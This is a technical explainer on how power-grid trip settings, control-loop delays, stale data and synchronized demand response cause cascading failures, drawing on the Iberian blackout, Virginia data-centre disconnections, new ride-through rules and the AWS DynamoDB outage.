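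Conventional power stations were also supposed to help, but several of the large ones produced the required reactive output less than 75 percent of the time, and faced no financial penalty for this under the rules. The grid operator also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected, partly because operators had disconnected some when the earlier swings lowered the voltage. Staff had to decide on and carry out each reconnection by hand. The grid fell out of step with Europe's 22 seconds after the first large trip, which was too soon for staff to connect the remaining reactors.

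The trip settings left very little margin even where owners had followed the rules. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods, while the harmonised European range stops at 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. A plant could therefore comply and still disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach. Some plants had thresholds lower than the rules permitted, and some tripped with no delay to let a brief spike pass.

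#### Why load shedding could not help

Spain and Portugal both had automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when frequency falls. Falling frequency usually means that demand exceeds generation, so removing some demand restores the balance. The schemes worked as designed that day, but generation was short only because generators were disconnecting in response to high voltage. Disconnecting customers could not lower the voltage and probably raised it further, since lines that carry less power supply more reactive power. Load shedding can also disconnect solar panels on the same local circuits as the customers, which removes generation when frequency is already falling.

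The panel simulated other remedies. More inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid, but a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

### Running the check

An engineer looking for this kind of weakness starts by collecting the settings of everything that can disconnect a site or move it to backup power, including the relays, the UPS, the generator controls and the cooling equipment. For each device, the engineer needs the high and low thresholds, the timers, any counter and how it reconnects to the grid. The settings should come from the installed equipment, because a design document may be out of date. The panel found that several Spanish power stations seemed to use the manufacturer's default voltage-support settings, which didn't make full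 use of what the grid code allowed.

Recorded behaviour is an even better guide. After July 2024, Dominion compared data centres' responses and found differences even between sites owned by the same company that had experienced similar voltage dips. Measurements at Dominion's own substations could not show what each data centre had done, so it needed high-resolution meters where each customer connected. By February 2026 it had them at 51 data centres. Some sites, both near the fault and far from it, had kept all their load on the grid through every dip, so distance did not explain which sites stayed connected.

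The next step is to compare the settings with ordinary disturbances, those that the grid's protection clears correctly. The utility has to supply data on these, including the reclosing sequence for each line. Dominion examined five years of clearing times before it required new customers to ride through six voltage dips of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. The July 2024 sequence is a good test because its times are public. The results for five invented sites are below.

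| Invented setting | Response to the dips of July 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Batteries take over below 50 percent voltage, and load returns after one second of normal voltage | Leaves at the first dip, is still on batteries at the second, and then returns; leaves and returns again at each of the other four |
| Moves to diesel below 50 percent voltage, with manual return | Leaves at the first dip and stays off |
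| Moves to diesel after three dips in a minute, with manual return | Leaves at the third dip and stays off |
| Moves to diesel after five dips in a minute, with manual return | Stays, because no minute contains five |
| Moves to diesel only if voltage stays below 50 percent for 250 milliseconds | Stays, because the longest dip lasts 66 |

The second and third of these sites need different changes, but a list of data centres that had disconnected from the grid would not show the difference between them. The engineer should therefore also record the dip at which each site disconnected.

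Then the engineer groups the sites by setting and adds up the megawatts in each group, which shows where settings have been copied. According to Savalia, data-centre companies reused reference designs from one campus to the next, so many sites now share the same choices. The largest group that would disconnect in a single disturbance matters more than the largest site, and the grid operator should say whether the grid can withstand losing that much at once. The total needs to include small installations. Rooftop solar systems in Spain were each smaller than one megawatt and largely invisible to grid operators, but their disconnecting still added to the imbalance.

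Finally, the engineer changes the settings so that no site disconnects during an ordinary disturbance. The engineer also staggers the remaining disconnections, keeping each delay within what the site's equipment can tolerate. Suppose ten sites, each drawing 100 megawatts, share an overloaded line whose voltage has fallen to 85 percent of normal. If they all disconnect after two seconds, the grid loses 1,000 megawatts of demand at once and the voltage may jump too high. If their timers are half a second apart, two sites might disconnect, which could relieve the line enough for the other eight to stay connected.

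Staggering works in that case because each disconnection improves the voltage for the sites that remain. But when the voltage is too high, each disconnection raises it further and pushes the next site towards its limit. With half-second steps, all ten might still disconnect within five seconds, which could give automatic equipment time to act but is too short for a human operator. The disconnections in Spain came in separate groups, and the spacing did not prevent the blackout. A wide gap between the voltages a grid normally reaches and those at which equipment disconnects is better protection against high-voltage trips.

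How load reconnects needs a similar check. NERC warned that large blocks of load reconnecting at the same time could cause new problems with voltage and with the balance of supply and demand. In Dominion's first two events, the load stayed disconnected for more than three hours, but in later ones most of it returned within about 1 to 15 minutes, so operators cannot assume they will have hours to prepare.

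### Who should change

Grid operators argue that the data centres should stay connected through such faults. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the July 2026 fault had cleared normally and that the data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnecting too early. PJM (2026) reported that David Souder, who directs its system operations, called the pattern "unsustainable". The sites that stayed connected in 2024 support this view by showing that at least some data centres can tolerate such faults.

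Changing a setting can also take only a software update. Schneider presented how its UPS behaves before and after one. With the older software, a unit that had gone to batteries waited one second for a stable grid and then returned its load to the grid gradually, over 10 seconds by default. With the update, a unit facing voltages like those of July 2024 would still draw on its batteries, but would return 90 percent of its load to the grid within 0.3 seconds of the voltage recovering. Schneider's figures cover only its own products and don't show how many installed units can take the update.

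Site owners answer that riding through a disturbance adds risk and work. Savalia accepts that data centres should retire their dip counters, but he points out that riding through lets a disturbance reach further into the building than current designs allow. Owners would have to install fault recorders, share their settings and test the site at 10 percent above and below normal voltage with the computers running. Some equipment needs a redesign that takes years, and part of the existing fleet cannot ride through at all.

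He also asks utilities to publish their reclosing sequences, since an owner can't set a counter to avoid an undisclosed pattern. This seems a fair request. NERC's own review told utilities to consider the possible loss of data centres when they configure reclosing. The timing calculation shows that either side could have prevented most of the loss in July 2024, but the owners' change would have been more robust. A different counter would have handled this sequence with a comfortable margin. The utility's delay would have worked only by fractions of a second, and only for counters with a one-minute window.

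Owners who withhold their settings may end up worse off. In its guidance, the Texas grid operator tells planners who are unsure of a data centre's settings to assume that it disconnects if voltage stays below 75 percent for 20 milliseconds, and that it stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. Under that assumption, every such site would have disconnected at the first voltage dip in July 2024. A site is modelled more favourably if its owner can document better performance.

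In Spain, the panel found that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, switched its reactors by hand, that regulators allowed a wide voltage range and did not use the plants' voltage control, and that many generators had unsuitable trip settings. The panel had no mandate to assign blame. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* quotes ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, as saying that the problem was voltage control, not renewables. Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing.

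The distinction between renewables and voltage control is sound, because the same solar farms could have helped lower the voltage in a different operating mode. The panel's recommendations, all voluntary, include using that mode wherever possible, along with automatic reactors and a strict 420-kilovolt limit. The panel also recommended that operators verify generators' protection settings and investigate every unexpected trip during normal operation. Investigating these trips might reveal a bad setting when only one generator has been lost.

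### The new rules for large sites

Until 2026, most North American rules on ride-through applied to generators. PJM had seen the electronics in wind and solar plants also disconnect during minor disturbances, and it adopted voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019. Data centres had no mandatory NERC standard of their own.

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued an alert on computing loads that listed "essential actions" and required responses by August 3. According to PJM (2026), the alert was meant to start reducing the risk while NERC wrote binding standards. In it, NERC asks planners to collect UPS settings, models of protective devices and details of how sites reconnect, which covers much of the first step of the check.

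The first of the new ride-through rules took effect in Texas on August 1, after the state's utility regulator approved it on July 9. In the version proposed by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, the rule covers sites of at least 75 megawatts where computing or similar electronic equipment makes up at least half of the demand. These sites must stay connected through specified voltage dips, return to 90 percent of their earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering, and stop using schemes that disconnect them solely because of the number of dips.

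ERCOT's proposal exempted sites that were already running or had approval to connect before November 14, 2025, and some other well-advanced projects. Existing sites could therefore keep the settings that had caused trouble. Some developers told ERCOT that they could meet the requirements with small changes, while others objected that the rule left out other kinds of large customer. Cooper (2026) wrote in November, in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, that the first facilities built to the standard were about to start operating. He supports the rule but has a commercial interest in it, because he runs ON.energy, a vendor. The ability of new facilities to survive a real fault is still unproven.

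In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the US transmission grid, told PJM that it was concerned by the lack of ride-through requirements in PJM's terms of service. On July 16, six days before the largest Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for computing loads by December 31. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026), NERC had already proposed this date, and the order made it enforceable. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027.

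Patel (2026) reported in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that the first standards passed their final industry ballot in October. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC the following month, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. But PJM had said in August that NERC's first phase would not set minimum ride-through times, which PJM expected in 2027. Henry (2026) reports in *Large Load Risk* that a NERC working group has suggested starting from the Texas rule for those times and adjusting it where a local grid needs changes.

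PJM's own proposal would take effect sooner. Its *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated September 1, would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage lines. It sets these minimum times, measured where the site connects to the grid.

| Voltage, as a percentage of normal | How long the site must stay connected |
| --- | --- |
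| Above 120 | No minimum |
| Above 110, up to 120 | 1 second |
| 90 to 110 | Continuously |
| 80 to just under 90 | 2 seconds |
| 50 to just under 80 | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50 | 0.25 seconds |

The longest dip of July 2024 lasted 66 milliseconds, about a quarter of the time the last row requires. A site that met these limits for each dip could still have disconnected because its equipment counted too many dips, so the draft also bars schemes that disconnect a site solely because of the number of dips. Where equipment limits make such a scheme unavoidable, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. The July 2024 sequence had six dips in 82 seconds, which is only just within that minimum.

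PJM filed its proposal with FERC on November 16 and asked for it to take effect on January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before they connect, and existing ones would have a year from the effective date or from the start of commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM (2026) says it already serves about 10,000 megawatts of this kind of load and expects up to 30,000 more by 2030. If FERC accepts the proposed dates, many of the data centres that disconnected in July 2026 could lawfully keep their settings until January 2028.

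PJM says the proposed standards would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if the data centres had followed them. This is plausible for the first wave of disconnections if the voltage dips resembled those of 2024. For the second wave, it depends on how high the voltage rose and for how long. The draft standards require a site to tolerate 110 to 120 percent of normal voltage for only one second. If enough sites still disconnected during the original fault, the resulting high voltage could last longer than that, and the standards would then allow other sites to disconnect.

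## Working out how much delay a control system can bear

The trip settings in Virginia and Spain included deliberate delays. Controllers also have delays that nobody chose, because measurements take time to arrive and commands take time to have an effect. Delay does harm in three ways. A late correction can push a process past its target. A controller can act on stale data, meaning information that was true when measured or checked but no longer is. And a program with a time limit for replies can treat a slow but working machine as failed.

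Engineers can calculate in advance how much delay makes a control loop overshoot. For failures caused by stale data or by timeouts, they have to study the order in which events can happen. The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 is a well-documented case of both kinds of failure.

### One loop correcting its own error

Suppose the level in an invented factory tank is too high, and the controller slows the inlet pump so that the level falls in proportion to the error. At a correction rate of 0.1 per second, an error of 10 centimetres makes the level fall by 1 centimetre per second, and an error of 5 centimetres makes it fall half as fast. Without delay, the level would settle smoothly. But if the reading is *T* seconds old, the controller responds to the error of *T* seconds ago. With *x* for the error and *k* for the correction rate,

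rate of change of *x* at time *t* = −*k* × *x*(*t* − *T*).

The outcome depends on *k* multiplied by *T*. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) sets out the cases. If *kT* is at most 1/e, about 0.37, a steady initial error shrinks to zero without crossing it. If *kT* is between 1/e and π/2, about 1.57, the error swings above and below zero, but the swings die away. If *kT* is above π/2, the swings grow. The table shows what happens if somebody switches on the tank's controller after the level has been 10 centimetres too high for a while.

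| Delay | *kT* | What the level does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | 0.3 | Falls towards the target without passing it |
| 10 seconds | 1 | Falls to 5 cm below the target, rises to 2.4 cm above it, and gradually settles |
| 20 seconds | 2 | Falls to 15 cm below the target, rises to about 21 cm above it, and swings further each time |

With the 20-second delay, the level reaches its target after 10 seconds, but the controller doesn't receive that reading until 30 seconds have passed. By then the level is 15 centimetres too low.

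*On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (2014) gives short derivations of both limits using only elementary mathematics. The limit of π/2 applies to a swing that neither grows nor dies away. In such a swing, the level moves fastest as it crosses the target. The controller must be correcting hardest at that moment, so it must be responding to the peak error from a quarter of a cycle earlier. The delay *T* is therefore a quarter of the cycle. For a smooth wave that repeats every *P* seconds, the top speed is 2π/*P* times the peak error, so *k* must equal 2π/*P*. Since *P* is 4*T*, *k* equals π/(2*T*), which means *kT* = π/2.

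To derive the limit of 1/e, suppose the error shrinks smoothly at a constant proportional rate *m*. The controller acts on an older error, which was larger by a factor of e^(*mT*), so *m* must equal *k*e^(*mT*). This factor grows as the error shrinks faster, and the equation has a solution only if *kT* is at most 1/e. With a longer delay, no steady rate of decline is possible and the level must cross its target.

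A loop's delay margin is the longest delay it can have before it becomes unstable. Here the margin is π/(2*k*), or 15.7 seconds for the tank. A controller that corrects twice as fast has half the margin. Slowing a controller down is an easy way to make it tolerate more delay, but it then takes longer to correct real disturbances. The formula assumes that the process responds immediately once the command takes effect. If a heavy valve or a large volume of water adds its own lag, the margin is smaller.

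### Controllers that average with their neighbours

Some controllers adjust to one another instead of to a fixed target. For example, ten cooling units might share a load by each moving its output towards the outputs of the units it is linked to. Each link has a weight that sets how fast the units adjust. At a weight of 0.1 per second, a gap of 10 kilowatts between two units makes each change its output by 1 kilowatt per second. Engineers use the same method to balance work between computers, combine sensor readings and keep vehicles in formation.

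Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, analysed how delay affects such a network. Their limit on delay uses the network's Laplacian matrix, a table with one row and one column for each controller. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of that controller's links, and every other entry is minus the weight of the link between the controllers for that row and column. For three controllers, all linked to each other with weight 0.1, the Laplacian is as follows.

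| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

An eigenvalue of this matrix is the rate at which one pattern of disagreement between the units shrinks without changing shape. Suppose unit A is 1 kilowatt above the average, B is 1 below and C is exactly on it. A is 2 kilowatts above B and 1 above C, so it lowers its output by 0.3 kilowatts per second. B rises at the same rate and C stays where it is. The pattern therefore shrinks at a rate of 0.3 per second, so 0.3 is an eigenvalue. One eigenvalue is always zero, because when all the units agree there is nothing to correct.

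If the links work equally in both directions, each pattern behaves like a single loop whose correction rate *k* is the pattern's eigenvalue. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue corrects fastest and has the smallest delay margin. This leads to the theorem as Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, restate it. The controllers settle on the average of their starting values if and only if

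*T* < π / (2 × largest eigenvalue).

When every controller has a link to every other, the largest eigenvalue is the link weight times the number of controllers. Ten controllers with links of weight 0.1 have a largest eigenvalue of 1 per second and can tolerate any delay below 1.57 seconds. Forty controllers with links of the same weight have a largest eigenvalue of 4 per second and can tolerate only delays below 0.39 seconds. Adding links can therefore make a system less tolerant of delay, because each controller adds up the corrections from all its neighbours and so reacts more strongly to equally outdated information.

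Other arrangements of the invented network have different delay limits. The last column gives the time the slowest pattern of disagreement would take to shrink by 63 percent without delay.

| Arrangement, with links of weight 0.1 | Number of links | Delay must be below | Time to agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 controllers, all linked | 45 | 1.57 seconds | 1 second |
| 40 controllers, all linked | 780 | 0.39 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
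| 40 controllers, 39 linked only to a central one | 39 | 0.39 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 40 controllers in a ring | 40 | 3.93 seconds | Nearly 7 minutes |

The network with a central hub needs a twentieth of the links of the fully linked network but tolerates no more delay, because the hub still reacts to 39 other controllers. Olfati-Saber and colleagues warn that networks with hubs are fragile to delay for this reason. They also give a quick check that doesn't require calculating eigenvalues. A network is stable if the delay is below π divided by four times the largest total link weight of any controller. For ten fully linked controllers, this gives a limit of 0.87 seconds, which is stricter than necessary but safe.

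A network can become unstable even if none of its links slows down. If an operator expands the group from 10 units to 40 and keeps the old settings, a one-second delay that was harmless before will cause growing swings. Reducing the weights from 0.1 to 0.025 would restore the 1.57-second limit. Giving a unit more information can also cause instability. Olfati-Saber and colleagues simulated a vehicle formation with delay, and it became unstable when one vehicle started using its position relative to one more neighbour.

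#### When only the neighbours' values are late

The theorem assumes that each controller's own value is as old as its neighbours' values. That is realistic if a central computer measures everything and broadcasts the results, but many machines read their own sensors almost immediately. *Consensus under Communication Delays* (Seuret, Dimarogonas and Johansson, 2008) proves that a group of such machines reaches agreement however long the communication delay is, if the links are symmetric and every controller has the same total link weight.

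Agents that reach agreement despite a delay may still agree on the wrong number. In one example, four agents start at 0, 5, 15 and 20, which average 10. If they begin before receiving anything from one another, the missing values count as zero and lower the result. They agree on 9.09 with a delay of 0.1 seconds, 6.25 with 0.6 seconds and 3.33 with 2 seconds. If they start with a full history of their neighbours' values, they agree on 10. Cooling units that settled at a third of the required output would look stable on a monitoring screen, so a stability test alone would not catch the fault.

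Even with a fast local sensor, a slow computer or valve delays the whole correction, including the part based on the controller's own value, so the stricter limit may apply again. Delays in real networks also differ from link to link and change over time. *Average consensus problems in networks of agents with delayed communications*, by Bliman and Ferrari-Trecate, gives conditions for agreement in those cases when the delays are unknown but bounded.

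### How one agent's error changes the risk for others

A stable network can still have large errors if something keeps disturbing it. Liu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, add random noise to the averaging model and ask how likely one agent is to fail when others already have. In their example, robots try to agree on a time to meet, and a robot fails if its proposed time differs from the group's average by more than a set tolerance.

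Average Value-at-Risk is the average size of an agent's deviation in its worst cases, such as the worst 10 percent, given what the other agents are known to be doing. A score based on this average is zero while the average is a small enough fraction of the tolerance, and infinite once it reaches the tolerance. When another agent fails, a formula updates everyone's score in one step. This takes much less computing than recalculating every score from scratch, so it could suit live monitoring.

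The score depends on how the agents are linked. In simulations of 20 agents in a line, the risk was highest next to the failed agent and fell quickly with distance. In a ring, it fell equally on both sides. When every agent was linked to every other, all had the same risk wherever the failure was. In a network with a hub, the hub had the highest risk. With delay, extra links could make the agents' errors more closely related and raise the risk near a failure.

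In *Distributionally Robust Cascading Risk Quantification in Multi-Agent Rendezvous*, Pandey and Motee (2025) use a similar model but assume that the noise's strength is known only within a range. They measure risk as how far an agent's expected deviation exceeds the tolerance, given that another agent has failed and the noise is as bad as the range allows. In simulations of 21 agents, the risk increased with the uncertainty about the noise. In fully linked networks and some rings, strengthening the links could also increase the risk.

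The formula the two papers share explains why. For each pattern of disagreement, it gives the variance, a measure of how widely the noise scatters the agents. If *z* is the pattern's eigenvalue multiplied by the delay, the variance is proportional to the delay multiplied by

cos *z* / (2*z*(1 − sin *z*)).

This expression is lowest when *z* is about 0.74. Below that, stronger links or more of them help by correcting errors sooner. Above it, they increasingly over-correct, and at π/2 the variance becomes infinite. For fully linked controllers with weights of 0.1 and a delay of half a second, the best group size is about 15, and the group stays stable up to 31. At 30 controllers, the typical disagreement is about 2.5 times as large as at 15. The fully linked networks in both papers' simulations have a *z* of about 1, so they are past the best point.

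Liu and colleagues also use the lowest value of the expression to calculate a minimum risk that no arrangement of links can avoid. If a design needs less risk than this, the engineer has to reduce the delay or the noise. None of the 10,000 random networks they simulated fell below the minimum. But the simulations used the same equations as the proof, so they test the mathematics and not how well it describes real equipment. For some pairs of agents, the calculated minimum is zero, so it doesn't rule out any level of risk.

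In these papers, "cascading" also means something weaker than one failure causing the next. The calculations show how likely one agent is to be far off given that another is, but not which went wrong first. In the fully linked network, the agents' errors are related only because they are measured against the group's average. If one of 20 agents is 4 units above the average, the other 19 must together be 4 units below it, or about 0.2 each. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't mean that the first agent's failure pushed the others off course.

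Both models are linear, so doubling an error doubles the correction, however large the error gets. A real pump has a maximum speed, and a protective relay does nothing until a threshold is reached, then disconnects everything at once. The models also assume a single constant delay, links that never fail and noise that follows a bell curve. They can help an engineer compare ways of linking controllers in normal operation, but not estimate the size of an event like those in Virginia or Spain, where devices dropped out of the network as it progressed. Liu and colleagues leave nonlinear behaviour and changing links to future work.

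### Stale data in the AWS outage

A network in which programs replace and delete one another's instructions has no simple delay margin. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes how a delayed program started a cascade on the night of 19 October 2025. The cascade disrupted AWS data centres in northern Virginia for more than 14 hours.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find it by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the network addresses of working machines. AWS updates the DNS records automatically with two programs, the Planner and the Enactor. The Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic, and the Enactor puts the plans into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate zones so that updates continue if one fails.

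Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of DNS records, retrying if another Enactor is updating the same record. This is usually quick, but that night one Enactor was much slower than normal, for reasons AWS does not give. The plan numbers in the next steps are invented to make the sequence easier to follow.

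1. The slow Enactor picks up plan 100, confirms that it is newer than plan 99, and starts work.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans. A second Enactor picks up plan 120 and quickly applies it to every record.
3. The slow Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main record and replaces plan 120 with plan 100. Its check has expired, but it does not repeat it.
4. The second Enactor, having finished, deletes plans much older than 120. Plan 100 is one of them, although it is now in use.

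The deletion at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time removed every address from DynamoDB's main record. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so staff had to repair it by hand. Having three Enactors protected against the loss of one, but it did not help here because the fault came from two of them working at different speeds.

The Enactor's freshness check was correct when it ran. Checking again at the moment of writing would have prevented the overwrite, provided no other program could change the record in between. Even after the overwrite, the record would not have been emptied if the clean-up program had been unable to delete a plan in use. AWS turned off both programs worldwide and said it would fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans before restarting them, but it did not say how.

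Equipment that receives commands over a network has the same weakness. Suppose one program tells a valve to open and a newer program tells it to close, but the first message arrives last. If the valve controller obeys whichever command arrived most recently, it will open the valve. If each command carries a sequence number, the controller can reject any command older than the last one it obeyed. This check happens at the valve, so a delay in transit cannot make its result out of date.

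An engineer can calculate how old a measurement can safely be by dividing the error the process can tolerate by the fastest rate at which the process can change. Suppose a sensor shows that a tank is 20 centimetres from overflowing, and the level can rise by at most 2 centimetres per second. Once that reading is more than 10 seconds old, the tank may already have overflowed. The sensor needs to time-stamp the reading, because a time stamp added on arrival wouldn't account for the time the reading took to get there.

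### Timeouts that removed healthy machines

The missing record soon affected machines that were working properly. AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual servers, which run on physical servers. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and must complete a check every few minutes to renew it. The check depended on the DynamoDB database, so leases gradually ran out across the region while the database was unreachable. Virtual servers that were already running were unaffected, but the system would not start new ones on a physical server without a lease. Customers who asked for more were told there was not enough capacity, even though the physical servers were working.

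Staff restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m., but the management program had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out before it could finish them. It finished renewing them at 5:28 a.m., after engineers had limited incoming work and restarted some of its computers. New virtual servers could then start, but the program that sends them their network settings also had a backlog, and some ran without a working connection.

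The next failure involved load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over many servers. A separate system regularly checks that each part is responding and removes any part that isn't. During the recovery, this system brought new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Some checks then failed even though the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy. The system restored the removed parts when a later check succeeded, so it kept removing and restoring them.

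All this switching overloaded the checking system and delayed its checks further. The delays triggered an automatic response that took load-balancer capacity in whole zones out of service, leaving some applications without enough for their traffic. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic response, which restored the healthy capacity and ended the connection errors. AWS has since said it will cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way.

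A missed reply to a health check may mean that the machine has failed, the network is slow or the checker is overloaded. A shorter timeout finds failed machines sooner but also removes more healthy ones. Removing a healthy machine adds load to the rest, which may slow them until they miss checks too. Before removing a machine, a checker could try to reach it by a second route. If many machines seem to fail at once, the checker should also allow for a fault in its own connection.

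Another long delay occurred in Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, where some servers' login credentials expired because the system could not renew them. Automatic software then tried to replace the servers, but new ones could not start. AWS did not finish restoring the affected groups until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after the DNS repair. Many of the servers may have needed only a new credential, although AWS does not say so.

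Some software could handle missing responses but not wrong ones. AWS's customer-support site switched to another region as designed, and it could bypass the system that looks up account details if that system didn't respond. But the system returned invalid data, so the site blocked legitimate customers.

This cascade happened in software. AWS reports that callers to some customers' phone lines heard busy tones or silence, but it does not report damage to physical equipment or machines behaving dangerously. The outage is good evidence of how stale checks and timeouts spread a fault between programs, but much weaker evidence of what would happen in a factory or hospital. A building controller that kept its program and settings on site could have kept working without AWS. If the controller needed the affected region for every command, it would have stopped receiving commands, and the effect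 on the building would have depended on what the controller did without them.

### A delay budget for one loop

To check whether a loop has enough margin, an engineer should add up the worst-case delay at each stage between a change in the process and the controller's effect on it. The invented figures below are for a cooling loop that corrects at 0.5 per second.

| Stage | Average delay, seconds | Worst delay, seconds |
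| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing: age of the latest reading | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Network: sending the reading and the command | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Computing: choosing the action | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Actuation: moving the valve | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.70 | 3.40 |

The sensing delay arises even if the sensor responds instantly. Seuret and colleagues point out that a controller taking readings at intervals uses information that gets older until the next reading. With a reading every half second, the age of that information ranges from zero to half a second.

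At a correction rate of 0.5 per second, the loop avoids oscillation with delays up to 0.74 seconds and stays stable up to 3.14 seconds. It should settle smoothly at the average total delay of 0.70 seconds, but it is unstable at the worst total of 3.40 seconds. One late message would not cause growing swings. But if the delay stayed at 3.40 seconds, the error would swing in cycles of about 13 seconds, each about a quarter larger than the one before. A minute of heavy network traffic at that delay could nearly triple the error.

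The engineer should add the worst delays of all the stages together because, although they would rarely all be slow by coincidence, a single fault can slow several of them at once. A burst of alarms, for example, fills the network and gives the computer more to process just when the loop has a real disturbance to correct. The engineer should therefore measure the delays under heavy load and during simulated faults. If a shared network has no fixed maximum delay, the controller needs to discard any message older than a set limit and fall back on a safe action. The limit for a constant delay is slightly too high when the delay keeps changing, which is another reason to leave a margin.

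A dedicated cable that cut the worst network delay to 0.1 seconds would bring the total delay down to 2 seconds. The loop would then be stable, but *kT* would be 1, as in the second row of the tank example, so it could still overshoot by half the original error. Slowing the correction rate to 0.1 per second would prevent oscillation without a new cable, even at a total delay of 3.40 seconds. However, the room would take about five times as long to recover after, for example, someone opened a door on a hot day.

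The same total is useful for checking the loop's other time limits. If a monitoring program allows 2 seconds for the valve to respond, the average delay of 0.70 seconds will pass, but a delay of 3.40 seconds will trigger a false report that the loop has failed. If the temperature can rise by 0.2 degrees per second, the reading behind the valve's latest movement could be off by almost 0.7 degrees.

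An AI agent's delay goes in the computing row. If a language model took up to 60 seconds to choose an action, the loop's correction rate could be no higher than about 0.006 per second without causing oscillation, even if there were no other delays. At that rate, the loop would need nearly three minutes to correct most of an error. This might be acceptable for adjusting a building's temperature target during the day while a faster conventional controller operates the valve. It would be far too slow for operating the valve directly if the server room could overheat in two minutes.

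## Preventing many controllers from acting at once or against each other

A control loop well within its delay margin can still cause trouble if thousands of others respond at the same moment to the same signal, such as a price, a clock time or a frequency threshold. Each controller does what its owner wants, but the grid has to absorb their combined effect. Even two controllers can cause problems if their goals differ, because each may keep undoing the other's work. This wastes energy and can wear out the equipment or make it unstable. Testing controllers one at a time doesn't reveal either problem.

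### The rebound after a pause

Electricity companies sometimes pay customers for permission to switch off their air conditioners when demand is high, a practice called demand response. In a hypothetical example, a company controls 10,000 air conditioners that draw 3 kilowatts each. On a hot afternoon each one runs 40 percent of the time, so about 4,000 run at any moment, drawing 12 megawatts in total. The company pauses them all for an hour. By then every room is too warm, so all 10,000 restart together and draw 30 megawatts, two and a half times as much as before the pause.

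Suppose each room warms by 2°C an hour with its air conditioner off and cools by 3°C an hour with it on. The thermostat lets the temperature drift half a degree either side of the target, so the air conditioner is normally off for 30 minutes and on for 20. After the pause, the rooms average 2°C above target and need 40 to 60 minutes of continuous cooling. Demand stays at its peak of 30 megawatts for 40 minutes, then falls to zero by the end of the hour as the units finish. Ten minutes later the first units come back on, and by minute 90 demand is at 30 megawatts again. These swings would never stop if all the rooms were identical, but real rooms and air conditioners differ, so their cycles would gradually drift out of step.

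*Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (Bendtsen and Sridharan, 2013) describes the same effect when a company broadcasts a change of temperature setting. Small changes can raise or lower total demand without much loss of comfort, but a sudden change synchronises the units' cycles and makes total demand swing.

The usual remedy is for each unit to wait a random time before restarting. The table shows the effects, in the invented case, of this remedy and of an alternative in which every unit limits its own running time until its room has recovered.

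| Restart rule | Highest demand | Average temperature above target in the last rooms to restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All together | 30 MW, immediately | 2°C |
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | 30 MW, after 10 minutes | 2.3°C |
| Random delay of up to 1 hour | 27 MW, after 1 hour | 4°C |
| Random delay of up to 2 hours | 22.5 MW, after 2 hours | 6°C |
| Each unit runs for 10 minutes in every 15, starting at a random point | About 20 MW, immediately | 2.2°C |

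The 10-minute delay warms rooms by at most a third of a degree. Demand climbs by 3 megawatts a minute instead of jumping by 30 at once, and the compressors' starting surges of current no longer coincide. But the peak is just as high, because every unit has to run for at least 40 minutes and the last one starts before the first has finished. Longer delays lower the peak, but only gradually, and they make some rooms very uncomfortable. With delays of up to two hours, the unluckiest customers go three hours without cooling.

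A delay does not remove the heat that built up during the pause. The pause avoided 12 megawatt-hours of consumption, and the air conditioners have to use about that much on top of their normal 12 megawatts to bring the rooms back to target. This takes about 40 minutes if they draw 30 megawatts in total, and an hour and a half if they draw 20, because only 8 megawatts are then left for the extra cooling.

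Limiting the running time still slows recovery but spreads it evenly across the rooms, so no room gets noticeably warmer than it was when the pause ended. The units also finish at more varied times, between 90 and 135 minutes after the restart. Demand dips to about 7 megawatts and then stays between about 10 and 13. However, the compressors have to tolerate the extra stops and starts. All these figures assume that a room warms at a constant rate, but a real room warms more slowly as it approaches the outdoor temperature.

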